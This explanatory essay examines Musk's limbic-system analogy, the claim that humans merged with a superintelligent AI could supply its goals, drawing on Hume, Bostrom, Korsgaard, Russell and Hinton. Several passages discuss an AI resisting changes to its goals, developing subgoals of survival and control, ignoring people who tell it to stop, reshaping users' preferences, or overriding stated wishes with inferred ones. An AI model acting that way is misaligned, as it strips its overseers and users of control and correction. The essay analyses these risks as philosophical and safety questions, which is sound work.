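# The limbic-system analogy: whether humans could supply the goals for a more intelligent AI

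## What Musk said and what the comparison claims

The limbic-system analogy describes what people would contribute to a mind that also contained a far more intelligent machine. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has offered it in interviews since 2017. In his account of the human brain, an old, simple part supplies the urges and a newer, much cleverer part works out how to satisfy them. In the analogy, people joined to a superintelligent AI would take the place of the old part. They would be the slow, unsophisticated component, but they would give the merged mind its reason to act. They would also keep the goal-setting role, which means deciding what the merged mind pursues.

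### The brain, the implant and the merger

"Limbic system" is a loose name for brain structures linked to drives and emotion, such as the amygdala and the hypothalamus, and scientists dispute which structures belong to it. The cortex is the outer part of the brain, which does much of its perceiving, planning and reasoning. Musk's picture of the two is close to the one in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a book-length blog post Tim Urban wrote in 2017 after interviewing him. Urban describes the brain's evolution as a series of bosses: one for heartbeat and breathing, a limbic one for the love, anger and fear of mammals, and finally a cortex that could think. The analogy relies on this account, to which neuroscientists have objections.

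A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. The best-known user of one is Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a swimming accident. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the operation on 28 January 2024 that made Arbaugh Neuralink's first patient. A surgeon removed a disc of skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, which lets Arbaugh move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

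A merger would go much further, joining a human brain and an AI so closely that they work as one mind. Arbaugh's implant, which reads movement intentions from one patch of cortex, is a long way from that, though Vance calls him the closest thing there is to a cyborg. The Nation (2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, the Google co-founder Larry Page and the futurist Ray Kurzweil among others who expect people and machines to merge. Musk adds a description of the role people would have afterwards.

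### From the boot loader to the third layer, 2014 to 2019

Musk expressed the worry before he used the analogy. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he tweeted on 3 August 2014 that he hoped people were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. *Superinteligencias futuras* (Alvy, 2015) gives a Spanish version of the tweet, in which he adds that this outcome is unfortunately more and more probable. A boot loader is the small program that runs when a computer starts up, loads the operating system, and then has nothing left to do.

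Neuralink was Musk's attempt to make the outcome of AI better. On 23 April 2017 he tweeted that the company's aspiration was to "avoid AI becoming other". In *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He’s Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack*, Shen (2017) took "other" to mean something like Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

In interviews with Urban that year, Musk explained how an implant might prevent it. He argued that people communicate with machines very slowly, by moving two thumbs over a phone, and that this slow link leaves the AI poorly integrated with them. The more separate the AI is, the more likely it is to turn on people, because nobody can be sure that its goals match theirs. With a fast enough link, the AI would become "you", and its relationship to the cortex would be "analogous to the relationship your cortex has with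 your limbic system". Urban explains that a person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and would likewise say "I got it" when the AI solved a problem. He admits that he could hold on to this idea only for moments at a time.

He also made the fair objection to Musk that a brain with an implant would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve everything but called it "directionally correct". Musk saw the alternative as being left behind like a house cat, which he then described as a good outcome.

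Musk did not address a gap in the bandwidth argument. A faster link lets more information pass between a person and an AI, but its speed doesn't determine which of them gives the orders. Urban's own list of dangers includes a hacker using a brain interface to change someone's vote, or to make them want to do something terrible, without their noticing.

In 2018 Musk's emphasis shifted from speed to how the cortex serves the limbic system. organism.earth, a website that collects quotations, quotes him as saying that people may believe the thinking part of them is in charge, but the limbic system mostly is, and the cortex spends most of its computing power trying to keep the limbic system happy. He said the best case was for AI to become a "tertiary cognition layer", his term for computing that adds a third layer to the limbic system and the cortex, a phone today and a superintelligent AI later.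 If billions of people used such an AI, he said, the future would be the sum of what they all wanted.

Musk gave his longest account of the brain side of the comparison in the 2019 *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He described a human being as a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it. One would expect the smart thing to control the dumb thing, he said, "but actually, the dumb thing controls the smart thing". In his account, the limbic system produces impulses such as hunger, tiredness and anger without any understanding of what the cortex is doing, and the cortex has to deal with them. His favourite example was the huge amount of thought that people put into sex with no intention of having children. He thought the arrangement worked, since he had never met anyone who wanted to delete either part. He suggested that a digital layer, as far above the cortex as the cortex is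 above the limbic system, could perhaps coexist peacefully with both.

Musk was not confident that Neuralink would let people merge with improving AI. When asked, he put the chance at "above zero percent". He wanted the interface to exist before superintelligence, or not long after.

In the same conversation, Fridman asked which side of the link would do the adapting. Musk answered that the machine would, by a huge margin, since the brain is "not that plastic". They were discussing signals and whether neurons can learn to treat an electrode as another neuron. A machine could adapt well enough to decode a brain without adopting its goals, so Musk's answer doesn't imply that the AI would bend to human wishes.

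### "Source of will", 2024

The analogy takes its present form from a phrase in the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 episode *Elon Musk*. Fridman asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species. Musk thought there was "some argument for humans as a source of will", or of purpose. He described the limbic system and the cortex again, then added the devices people already own as a tertiary layer. He pointed out that dating apps use gigawatts of computing to serve a very old urge. He reasoned that the limbic system provides the will to do something, which passes through the cortex to the tertiary layer. In a benign scenario, the AI might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy".

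Fridman objected that will is more than limbic, since people also want power. "That's limbic too, I think," Musk replied. When Fridman said that people want to relieve the suffering of others, Musk agreed that some do, though not everybody. Fridman then asked whether the aims that groups form, which are more complex than any individual's, might supply the objective for a general AI. Musk conceded that there are "fairly cerebral, or higher level goals". His own was to understand the universe, which he hoped would interest the AI too.

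These replies are somewhat inconsistent. If any motive Fridman names can be reclassified as limbic, the claim that will comes from the limbic system is uninformative. If some goals are cerebral, the cortex produces wants as well as serving them, and the limbic system is not the only starting point of the chain. The hope that the AI will itself be curious about the universe would also give the top layer an interest that does not come from the layers below.

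This comparison also differs from the one Musk gave Urban in 2017. In that version, the AI is to the cortex as the cortex is to the limbic system, so the whole human brain, including its reasoning, takes the limbic system's place. The AI could then serve a person's considered plans. In the 2024 version, wants start in the limbic system alone, and the cortex only passes them on. An AI built on the 2017 pattern might help someone keep a resolution to stop gambling, but it is hard to say why one built on the 2024 pattern should favor the resolution over the urge.

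### The 2025 post and the 2026 interviews

A year later Musk described the influence as running the other way, from AI to the limbic system. On 21 August 2025, according to TelecomLive's *Elon Musk’s bizarre prediction for future*, he posted on X that AI "is obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system". In video-game slang, to one-shot an opponent is to finish it with a single hit. *Futurism* quotes the rest of the post, in which he predicted that AI would still raise the birth rate and added that "we're gonna program it that way". *Futurism* found this self-contradictory, given how many lonely people were already falling for chatbots. The remark about programming fits the analogy poorly, because if programmers can use an AI to decide how many children people will have, the limbic system looks more like something the AI acts on than the source of its goal.

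Much earlier, in the interview behind Axios' *Elon Musk*, where he argued that humans must merge with machines, Musk also warned of propaganda that AI could refine within milliseconds by watching how people react to it online. Gizmodo quotes him calling AI "a de facto neurotransmitter tonnage maximizer". Neurotransmitters are the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Gizmodo reads the phrase generously, as a prediction that the successful AIs will be those that maximise what feels good, rewards people or extends life. Taken literally, it describes a machine that maximises the chemistry of satisfaction, which people could have without getting what they wanted.

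By 2026 Musk's interviews had turned to whether people would control AI at all, and he kept answering no. On the Dwarkesh Podcast of 5 February he said that if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". He thought people could only try to give the AI the right values, and he had in mind the mission of his company xAI, to understand the universe. He argued that an AI with that mission would keep humanity around because people are more interesting than rocks. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why it would not prefer something more interesting than people, Musk answered that eliminating humanity would yield a trivial number of extra robots and lose all the information in how humans might develop. He presented this as probable, not certain.

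That argument does not rely on the limbic system. The AI gets its purpose from a mission its makers chose, and people survive because they are worth watching.

Musk was no more hopeful in July, when he told Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, because nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of a vastly more intelligent AI. "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point," he said, according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). The magazine's article, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, reports his view that AI will eventually control almost everything, and remarks that looking on the bright side suits his business interests. He told his biographer Walter Isaacson much the same on 20 October. In the Chinese translation of that conversation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says that human control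 is not feasible from an engineering standpoint once machines think a million times better than people, and that a superintelligence might observe humanity from a distance, as people do chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

Musk may be able to hold all these views and the analogy too. The 2026 questions were about humans and AIs as separate populations, and he had always argued for merging because separate humans would lose. But when Patel pressed him on control, he fell back on values and curiosity and did not mention merging as the way to keep control.

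His remarks about the boot loader are harder to reconcile. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he could describe what he dreaded in 2014 as a possible success, if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety. On 1 December, the magazine *Tablet* released an hour-long interview with him for its podcast *God Coded*, and two Chinese outlets gave different accounts of his view. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited translation, he says humans may be only the boot program for a super-AI, though he is still on the human team. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026) reports that he refuses to reduce humans to a boot program because digital superintelligence has yet to prove reliable, while humans have proved themselves on Earth and are therefore the safety net.

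The two reports are compatible if Musk fears the first outcome and argues for the second, but they still describe humanity as a backup rather than a source of will. Other images from the same interview don't clarify the role humans would have. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) reports that he called people the gods of Optimus, Tesla's robot, while Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* reports that he expects people to worship AI.

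The boot loader and the limbic system are rival analogies for the relationship between humans and a more intelligent AI. In both, a simpler system comes before a more powerful one, but they differ in how long the simpler system matters. A boot loader matters only at startup, while a limbic system keeps producing drives such as hunger, which the cortex has to keep responding to. When Musk proposes to give an AI the right values and then let it run, he gives humans a role like the boot loader's, not the continuing role that the limbic-system analogy implies.

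### Three claims in one comparison

Musk's comparison runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The supply claim is that humans supply the wants that the AI satisfies. The phrase "source of will" refers to this claim, and the 2018 and 2024 interviews are mostly about it.

The control claim is that humans could notice the AI going wrong and stop or redirect it. The example behind "The dumb thing controls the smart thing" supports only the supply claim, although the wording sounds like the control claim. Similarly, a house cat's hunger determines what its owner does at six in the evening, but the owner decides whether the cat goes to the vet. In his 2026 interviews, Musk denies the control claim for people and AI in general but leaves open whether the AI would keep acting on what people want.

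The identity claim is that the AI is part of the person. It was central to the 2017 version ("it's you"), and it changes what the other two claims would mean. If the AI is part of me, its decisions are mine, which seems to remove most of the worry about who controls whom. Some of it remains because people can lose control to parts of themselves, as in addiction. The identity claim also doesn't follow from the supply claim, since a butler can work entirely to his employer's wishes and still be a different person.

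### The argument in numbered steps

Musk has never laid out his reasoning in order. The version below keeps to what he said and adds the missing steps.

1. In the human brain, the limbic system is the source of wants, and the far more intelligent cortex works to satisfy them.
2. This arrangement is stable even though the limbic system does not understand the cortex. So a less intelligent part of a mind can set the goals of a more intelligent part.
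3. In a merger, the AI would stand to the human brain as the cortex stands to the limbic system.
4. The AI would have no wants of its own that compete with those it receives from people.
5. The AI would go on needing living people as the source of those wants, and could not simply work them out once and carry on alone.
6. The wants would remain the people's own, and would not be products of the AI that serves them.

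Conclusion: people who merged with AI would hold the goal-setting role, however far the AI surpassed them in intelligence.

Musk states the first two premises outright. The third is the analogy, which has the two versions already described, with either the whole brain or only the limbic system at the bottom.

Musk leaves the last three premises unstated, and some of his own remarks count against them. He told Urban that separate AIs might have goals contrary to human interests, so premise 4 isn't true of machines in general, and the merger or the AI's design would have to make it true. For premise 5 he offers only a rhetorical question, "Why do anything at all?", which suggests that an intelligence without a limbic system would have no reason to act. Even if that is right, the AI needs only a goal from somewhere, and a fixed mission would be enough. In the *Tablet* interview, as 虎嗅网 reports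 it, Musk himself proposed such a mission, which was to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. The 2025 post casts doubt on premise 6.

The conclusion is only that humans could supply the AI's goals. To control the AI as well, people would need to recognize when it had misread what they wanted, or had satisfied it in a way they would hate, and that requires some understanding of what the AI was doing. According to premise 2, the limbic system has no such understanding of the cortex.

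## The case that humans would supply the will

There is a better case for Musk's conclusion than the one he tends to make in interviews. It draws on how the brain seems to work, what intelligence is, what a very fast connection might do to the boundary between a person and a machine, and how many people would have such a connection. These arguments are mostly independent, so if one fails, the others could still hold.

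### Crude signals and clever learners

The limbic-system analogy offers a counterexample to the usual reason for expecting people to lose control of a superintelligent AI, which is that less intelligent beings never control more intelligent ones for long. Musk himself gave this reason in 2026, using a comparison with chimpanzees. Hunger is about as simple as a mental state gets. It contains no information about supermarkets, recipes or wages, yet hungry people use all they know about these things to get food. The process that produces hunger doesn't have to be smarter than the one that plans dinner, because the planning is done to satisfy the hunger, not to get free of it, and a more intelligent planner would satisfy it better. If brains work like this, a gap in intelligence doesn't prove that the less intelligent side must lose control.

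Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, has given this idea a technical form. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 conversation with Patel, he described a man who had lost his emotions to brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever compared emotions to a value function, which in machine learning estimates, partway through a task, how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong without waiting for checkmate. He thought evolution may have hard-wired emotions into the human value function, and that their simplicity may make them useful in a very broad range of situations. He gave hunger as an exception because it misleads people who are surrounded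 by food.

Sutskever was recalling a single case he had read about, and he hedged most of the conclusions he drew from it. The case also isn't enough to support Musk's argument, because a value function estimates progress towards a reward but doesn't choose the reward. When Patel asked whether a model could pick up the same thing from pre-training, when it learns from enormous quantities of text, Sutskever said it could, though he wasn't certain. An AI that had absorbed something like emotion from human writing wouldn't need a living human to provide it.

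In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) propose doing something similar deliberately. They divide human values into those people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. They suggest starting an AI with the mammalian part, which includes attachment, anger and playfulness, and letting it work out the rest by studying people. They describe the result as mammalian values merged with AI cognition. This is Musk's stack without the human cortex, but the AI would also have its own limbic system and would use living people only as a source to learn from.

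A 2026 proposal for "limbic grounding" keeps humans in the limbic role and makes the analogy a design requirement. It describes AI as a new cortex-like layer that has learned what emotions look like but has nothing at stake, so it should stay answerable to the emotional systems of the people it serves. Obedience wouldn't be enough, because a sufficiently clever layer could follow the letter of an instruction and defeat its purpose. The proposed interface is modeled on the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that, on this account, detects conflicts between a person's motives and plans. Unlike a chat window, which only passes messages back and forth, it would keep a lasting record of someone's values and flag AI output that departed from them. The proposal is consistent with Musk's view of which layer should supply the wants, but it doesn't assume, as he confidently does, that the more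 intelligent layer will go along with this. It treats the cooperation between the brain's layers as an achievement that engineers have yet to reproduce.

### Intelligence does not settle what to want

Hume reached a similar conclusion without appealing to anatomy. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Some reasoning, such as mathematics, concerns only the relations between ideas and doesn't prompt action by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt. Other reasoning concerns causes and effects, and it helps people get what they like and avoid what they dread. Someone who cared about neither the cause nor the effect could learn of the link between them without being moved to act. Reason therefore directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else.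 Hume concluded that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions", since only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back and reason can't stop an action any more than it can start one.

Hume supports this by arguing that a passion such as anger can't be false, because it doesn't represent anything. It can be called unreasonable only when it depends on a mistaken belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Without such a mistake, he says, it isn't contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

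Hume's passions include much more than Musk's urges. Musk had no real reply when Fridman objected that people also want to relieve suffering, but Hume could have replied that this desire is itself a passion. He counts benevolence among the instincts in human nature, along with the love of life and kindness to children. He calls such passions calm because they cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. On this view, a gambler who keeps a resolution to stop is acting on a calm passion that is stronger than a violent one. Hume's argument therefore fits the 2017 version of the analogy, in which the whole brain is the bottom layer, better than the 2024 version.

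He also gives reason more influence than the word "slave" suggests. If someone longs for a piece of fruit and then learns that it tastes bad, the longing stops. In a merged mind, the AI would be much better informed than the human part, so it would do most of the correcting. It could change many wants by changing beliefs, without changing any basic desires.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) similarly argues that a machine with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence might devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculating digits of pi for ever. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal,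 and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom draws support from Hume's view that beliefs alone don't motivate action, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate anyone who holds them, a machine could have other desires strong enough to override them, or become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. His argument also doesn't require every goal to be rational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

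If Bostrom is right, an AI won't discover what to pursue just by getting smarter, and Musk proposes that people should supply its goals. But the AI could have many other goals instead. Bostrom says that his thesis shows only what is logically possible, and that an AI that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Small errors in the AI's values would also matter. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious but fails to notice that the family loves it.

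Bostrom also argues that agents have a reason to protect their final goals, since a future self with different goals won't work towards the present ones. This supports Musk's case if the AI starts out wanting what its people want, but otherwise it gives the AI a reason to resist being changed.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard rejects the account of reason that Musk shares with Hume. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 Tanner Lectures, begins with the fact that people can notice their own desires. A lower animal simply acts on what it wants, but a person can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. The desire becomes a reason only if the person endorses it after reflection. Even people who do whatever they feel like have accepted the principle that the desire of the moment is reason enough. Korsgaard says such a person thinks of herself as "the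 slave of her passions", which is itself a view she has adopted through reflection.

She accepts that urges often win. She takes a distinction between power and authority from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher. People don't always do what they have decided on reflection to do, but they accept that reflection has the right to govern them, and they feel guilt and regret when they go against it. Musk's remark that the dumb thing controls the smart thing is about power. Someone who eats the cake after resolving not to, and then regrets it, has shown that hunger is powerful but also that they never accepted its authority.

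In *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986), Korsgaard attacks Hume's reasoning as well as his conclusion. She argues that doubts about whether reason can motivate people depend on a prior doubt about whether it can show them what to do, so motivation alone can't settle the matter. Her later paper *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* examines the one role that Hume's followers leave to reason, which is finding means to ends. She argues that the rule "take the means to your ends" can't stand alone, because it binds nobody unless other principles determine which ends people should adopt. Stephen Finlay defends the desire-based side in *Against All Reason?* (2010). He argues that such a rule could exist only if it were reasonable to expect people to follow it and possible for them to break it, and he finds no version that meets both conditions. If he is right, the rule that Korsgaard's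 argument starts from doesn't exist.

Philosophers haven't settled this, and for machines it may not matter much. An AI could be excellent at finding means to its ends without ever asking whether those ends were worth having, which is all Bostrom's thesis requires. The question matters a good deal for the human half of a merger. If Korsgaard is right, people should contribute their considered judgement, which comes from the part of the mind that reflects. But the AI would presumably be far better at reflecting than they are. If authority comes from reflection, people would keep that authority only if the AI's reflection counted as their own.

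### The bandwidth argument

Musk thinks the will would count as humans' own if their connection to the AI were fast enough. In *Neuralink and the Future of Humanity*, a 2024 conversation with Fridman, he put the average person's output at less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. A word carries more than one bit, so the true figure is probably a little higher, but the difference hardly matters beside an AI that can communicate at trillions of bits per second. Musk said that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for a few words, and that it would be "like talking to a tree".

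Without a fast link to humans, an AI would act on its own and become the separate party that Musk fears. A fast link is supposed to prevent this by leaving no separate party that could have rival goals.

By Musk's own figures, an implant would still leave a large gap. He hoped one might reach a megabit per second in about five years, which is far faster than speech but a million times slower than a terabit per second.

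The argument also assumes that fast communication can turn two agents into one. The computers of rival trading firms respond to each other far faster than people can talk, yet the firms remain rivals. Urban's defence of the idea in Wait But Why relies on how a merger would feel. Someone torn between working and putting it off still feels like a single self, and he suggests that a disagreement with an implanted AI would likewise feel like thinking. Perhaps it would, but an AI with objectives of its own might feel the same to its user, who would then find those objectives harder to notice. Companies train their models before anyone connects to them, and a faster connection wouldn't remove any goals left by that training.

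The analogy suggests that speed isn't very important. A hunger signal carries very little information. If the limbic system can set goals with signals that crude, a person should be able to set them by typing on a phone. Musk even told Fridman that a slow channel may be good for people, because it forces them to work out what matters most before they speak. A defender can answer that a fast link would let people correct an AI before it did much damage. That is a fair point, but it is more about controlling the AI than supplying its goals.

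Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also hopes for higher-bandwidth brain interfaces. He co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company, in a personal capacity, and OpenAI invested in it in January 2026. The company raised $252 million, according to Tom's Hardware, and aims to increase the bandwidth and brain coverage of interfaces by several orders of magnitude, though its research is at an early stage. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains that avoiding major surgery is attractive because some in the field believe such devices will never become consumer products if they require it.

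The company's stated mission is to maximise "human ability, agency, and experience", which suggests that people would keep making the decisions. But OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) also describes future AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals, which would give the AI some influence over what those signals are taken to mean.

Altman's reasons for wanting a merger overlap only partly with Musk's. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he called it "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", which is close to Musk's hope that a merged AI would no longer be a separate party. Altman also used the boot-loader image, for what people will become if they don't merge successfully. But he thought that becoming close friends with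 a chatbot could count as a merge, so speed isn't essential to his version. He also gave people no limbic role. He thought the merge had already begun and that machines were influencing people, with phones telling them what to do and social media feeds determining how they felt.

Altman was still using the word "merge" in June 2025, when TechRadar quoted him as writing that "the merge happens slowly". By May 2026 he was describing OpenAI's products more modestly, as tools to "augment and elevate people", in a tweet reported by The Nation.

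Sutskever's interest in a better Neuralink has more to do with understanding. Web Directions' *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a summary of his interview with Patel, describes an interface called "Neuralink plus plus", offered as a speculative answer to how humans and AI could coexist in the long run. People would become part AI and receive the AI's understanding wholesale, which would keep them fully involved. Sutskever's idea uses a device like Musk's but not much of the analogy, because it requires people to understand what the AI understands, while Musk's limbic system gets its way without understanding the cortex at all. Sutskever also discussed building an AI that cares about sentient life, including itself, and humans would not have to supply that concern.

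### Adding up billions of wills

Musk also told Urban that if AI is linked to the will of a great many humans, the outcome will be one that a great many humans want, "because it would be a function of their will". He imagined billions of "human-AI symbiotes" making decisions about the future together. The argument works only for large numbers of people because it relies on spreading power out. If everyone came from Superman's home planet there would be no problem, he said, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster. The same thinking lay behind OpenAI, which he and Altman founded as a non-profit that would publish its discoveries for anyone to use.

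The argument doesn't require anyone to direct their AI especially well, since other people's AIs would limit the damage. But the brain has nothing comparable, since a cortex doesn't have to serve billions of limbic systems that disagree. Someone would have to decide how to combine everyone's wills, and people with more computing power would probably count for more.

Sarma and Hay are hopeful that a superintelligence might find ways to satisfy both sides of a disagreement, even in large conflicts. They imagine two friends, one of whom wants Indian food and the other Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second really wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit them both. Such solutions may be harder to find when both sides want the same piece of land.

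Musk and Urban's own views pose a more serious difficulty. Urban calls humanity's collective intelligence the Human Colossus and thinks it is set up to build new technology as quickly, rather than as safely, as possible. Musk complained to him that "the collective will is not attuned to the danger of AI". In 2015 Musk said that people shouldn't build superintelligence, but by 2017 he had accepted that they would. So humanity's collective will was already producing what he feared, and it isn't obvious why connecting that will more tightly to AI would make it wiser.

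### The mother and the baby

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped to make modern AI possible, also hopes that a less intelligent party can influence a more intelligent one. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, as Fortune (2025) reports, he said that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Musk would presumably count the limbic system's control of the cortex as another. Hinton expected capable AI agents to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He thought that developers should give AI agents something like maternal instincts instead of trying to dominate them.

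The mother acts for the child because she cares about it. Hinton expects AI mothers to keep this concern, and Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying that most "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they won't want people to die. This is Bostrom's point that agents protect their goals, used here as a reason for hope. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

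Hinton was still promoting the idea in February 2026. TechCentral.ie quotes him explaining that "an assistant is someone you can fire", whereas nobody can fire their mother. Its columnist calls the metaphor sexist for assuming that care is feminine. That objection is mostly to the wording, since a devoted father would serve just as well. Hinton's proposal itself is more startling, because people would give up the power to dismiss the AI.

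In Hinton's analogy, where the AI is like a mother and humans are like her baby, humans would give up most of the goal-setting role. A mother responds to crying much as an owner responds to a hungry cat, and she decides what to do about it. Hinton's AI would itself want people to do well, and it could overrule them for their own good. In Musk's analogy, by contrast, the AI gets its wants from people and has none that compete with theirs.

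The cortex serves the limbic system not out of affection but because the two share a body and a blood supply, die together, and have been fitted to each other by many millions of years of evolution. An AI connected to a person by a cable could keep running on its servers after that person died, and a superintelligent one might manage a whole civilisation with no humans in it. Unless the connection had made the AI part of the person, keeping it in that role would require its designers to make it unable or unwilling to act without a human. Altman's team relies on its members caring about each other, which is close to what Hinton is asking for. An AI that cared about people in that way would look after them with or without an implant.

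## The case that the role would be empty

Critics of the limbic-system analogy think a person who merged with an AI could end up like a patient in a good hospital, who gets excellent care but decides almost nothing. The AI would work for the person, but the person would no longer choose its goals, so the goal-setting role would be empty.

Richard Price raised a related doubt in his May 2017 essay *Does Neuralink Solve the Control Problem?* The control problem is how people can stay in charge of machines more capable than themselves. *Iaraka River leaf chameleon* (2017), a post on Scott MacLeod's blog, quotes Price's summary. Price took Musk's idea to be that people need to merge with AI to ward off superintelligence, and he argued against it. MacLeod thought the question might be a straw man, but it was fair to ask whether Neuralink would work, because Musk did present it as a way to keep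 AI from becoming a rival.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, quotes Musk's comparison and doesn't dismiss the engineering. He points out that the brain learns to control a robot arm or interpret signals from a cochlear implant without anyone first having to decipher how it encodes information. He objects to people needing the surgery at all. "If humans need brain surgery merely to survive the threat" from their own technology, he writes, perhaps they have made a mistake at some point.

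Musk could agree with that, since he had once opposed building superintelligence himself, and a remedy for a mistake can still be worth having. The remark also leaves open whether human wants would still set the goals after the surgery. Just before Musk's prediction, Russell quotes a more damaging one by Kurzweil, who expects the non-biological part of a merged mind to become able to "model, simulate and understand fully the biological part". Kurzweil welcomes this, but an AI that understood its person completely might not need to wait for the person's requests.

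### One novel, three ways to help

An AI that serves a person can act on their stated wants (what they say they want), their inferred wants (what the AI concludes they want), or their corrected wants (what the AI judges they would want if they were better informed).

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) shows how differently an AI could respond to a command, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes the command literally stops in the middle of the highway, and one with a little common sense pulls onto the shoulder. A car that tries to work out the passenger's intention concludes that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the first rest stop. The last car stops at the gym without waiting for a command, because it believes the passenger could use a workout. Yampolskiy calls this delegated control, and says that the AI is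 then in control.

The same thing can happen with larger goals. A woman who has been writing a novel for six years might tell the AI connected to her brain that she wants to finish it.

If the AI takes her words literally, it can quickly finish the book itself. It has read the draft, it can imitate her style, and she didn't say who should do the writing. She would then have a finished novel, but she probably wanted to write it herself. She could add that she must write every word, but the AI could then get her to the last page by persuading her to cut the second half. She can keep adding conditions, but an AI much more intelligent than she is will find loopholes she hasn't thought of.

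The AI can also influence what she says. If it succeeds whenever she says she is satisfied, it can succeed by helping her write a better book or by lowering her standards. Russell thinks social media already works like this. An algorithm that selects posts to maximise clicks can show people what they like, but he argues that it does better by changing their preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. It can make someone's politics more extreme without having any political opinions, because the user's mind is part of the environment it learns to modify. This is Russell's reasoning about what such an algorithm would learn to do, and experiments are needed to find out how much AI really changes what people want.

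Advocates of the merger can reasonably reply to the loophole problem that people give vague instructions all the time, and competent helpers don't take them literally. An editor who heard "I want to finish my novel" wouldn't ghost-write it overnight. But the editor gets this right by guessing what the writer means, so the reply replaces stated wants with inferred ones. It also doesn't solve the steering problem. An editor can talk a writer into lower standards too, but the writer can ask a friend whether the new ending is any good. A writer who has merged with the AI may be relying on it to judge the friend's answer.

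Suppose the AI goes by its own model of her instead. It has noticed that she opens the manuscript after arguments with her sister, slows down towards the end of every chapter, and hasn't mentioned publishers for two years. It concludes that she wants to have the novel there to go back to, and doesn't really want to finish it. So it keeps her supplied with interesting problems in chapter nineteen, and it may well be right about her.

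She never asked for this, though. Repeating that she wants to finish won't necessarily help, because the AI has already counted her saying so as evidence, and not very strong evidence. Russell writes that once a machine becomes certain it knows the objective perfectly, it is no longer coupled to the human, and "what the human does no longer matters". It won't ask whether a plan is acceptable, and it will carry on while people jump up and down and scream at it to stop.

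A brain interface would give the AI more to infer from. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes an AI layer between a user's brain signals and any action. The layer would learn to interpret subconscious signals that come before the user consciously plans a movement. The boundary between the user's intention and the AI's action might eventually become almost invisible.

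*Towards a Science Exocortex* (2024), which proposes extending a scientist's mind with a swarm of AI agents, treats something like this as an aim. Ideally, the AI's contributions should feel like the output of the person's own low-level mental processes. Returning to a task the agents have worked on in the meantime should feel like returning to a problem after a break, when new ideas seem to come from nowhere. With such a system, the novelist would sit down on Monday with a new ending in her head and no idea whether she had thought of it. She might be delighted, but she would find it just as hard to tell where a new goal had come from, and she is unlikely to object to a goal she takes for her own.

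The exocortex proposal also offers a partial defence. People can practise with a tool until it feels like an extension of their body and will. A violinist doesn't experience the bow as a separate agent, and nobody worries that the bow is choosing the music. But a more intelligent AI could model the person using it and act on that model, which a bow cannot do.

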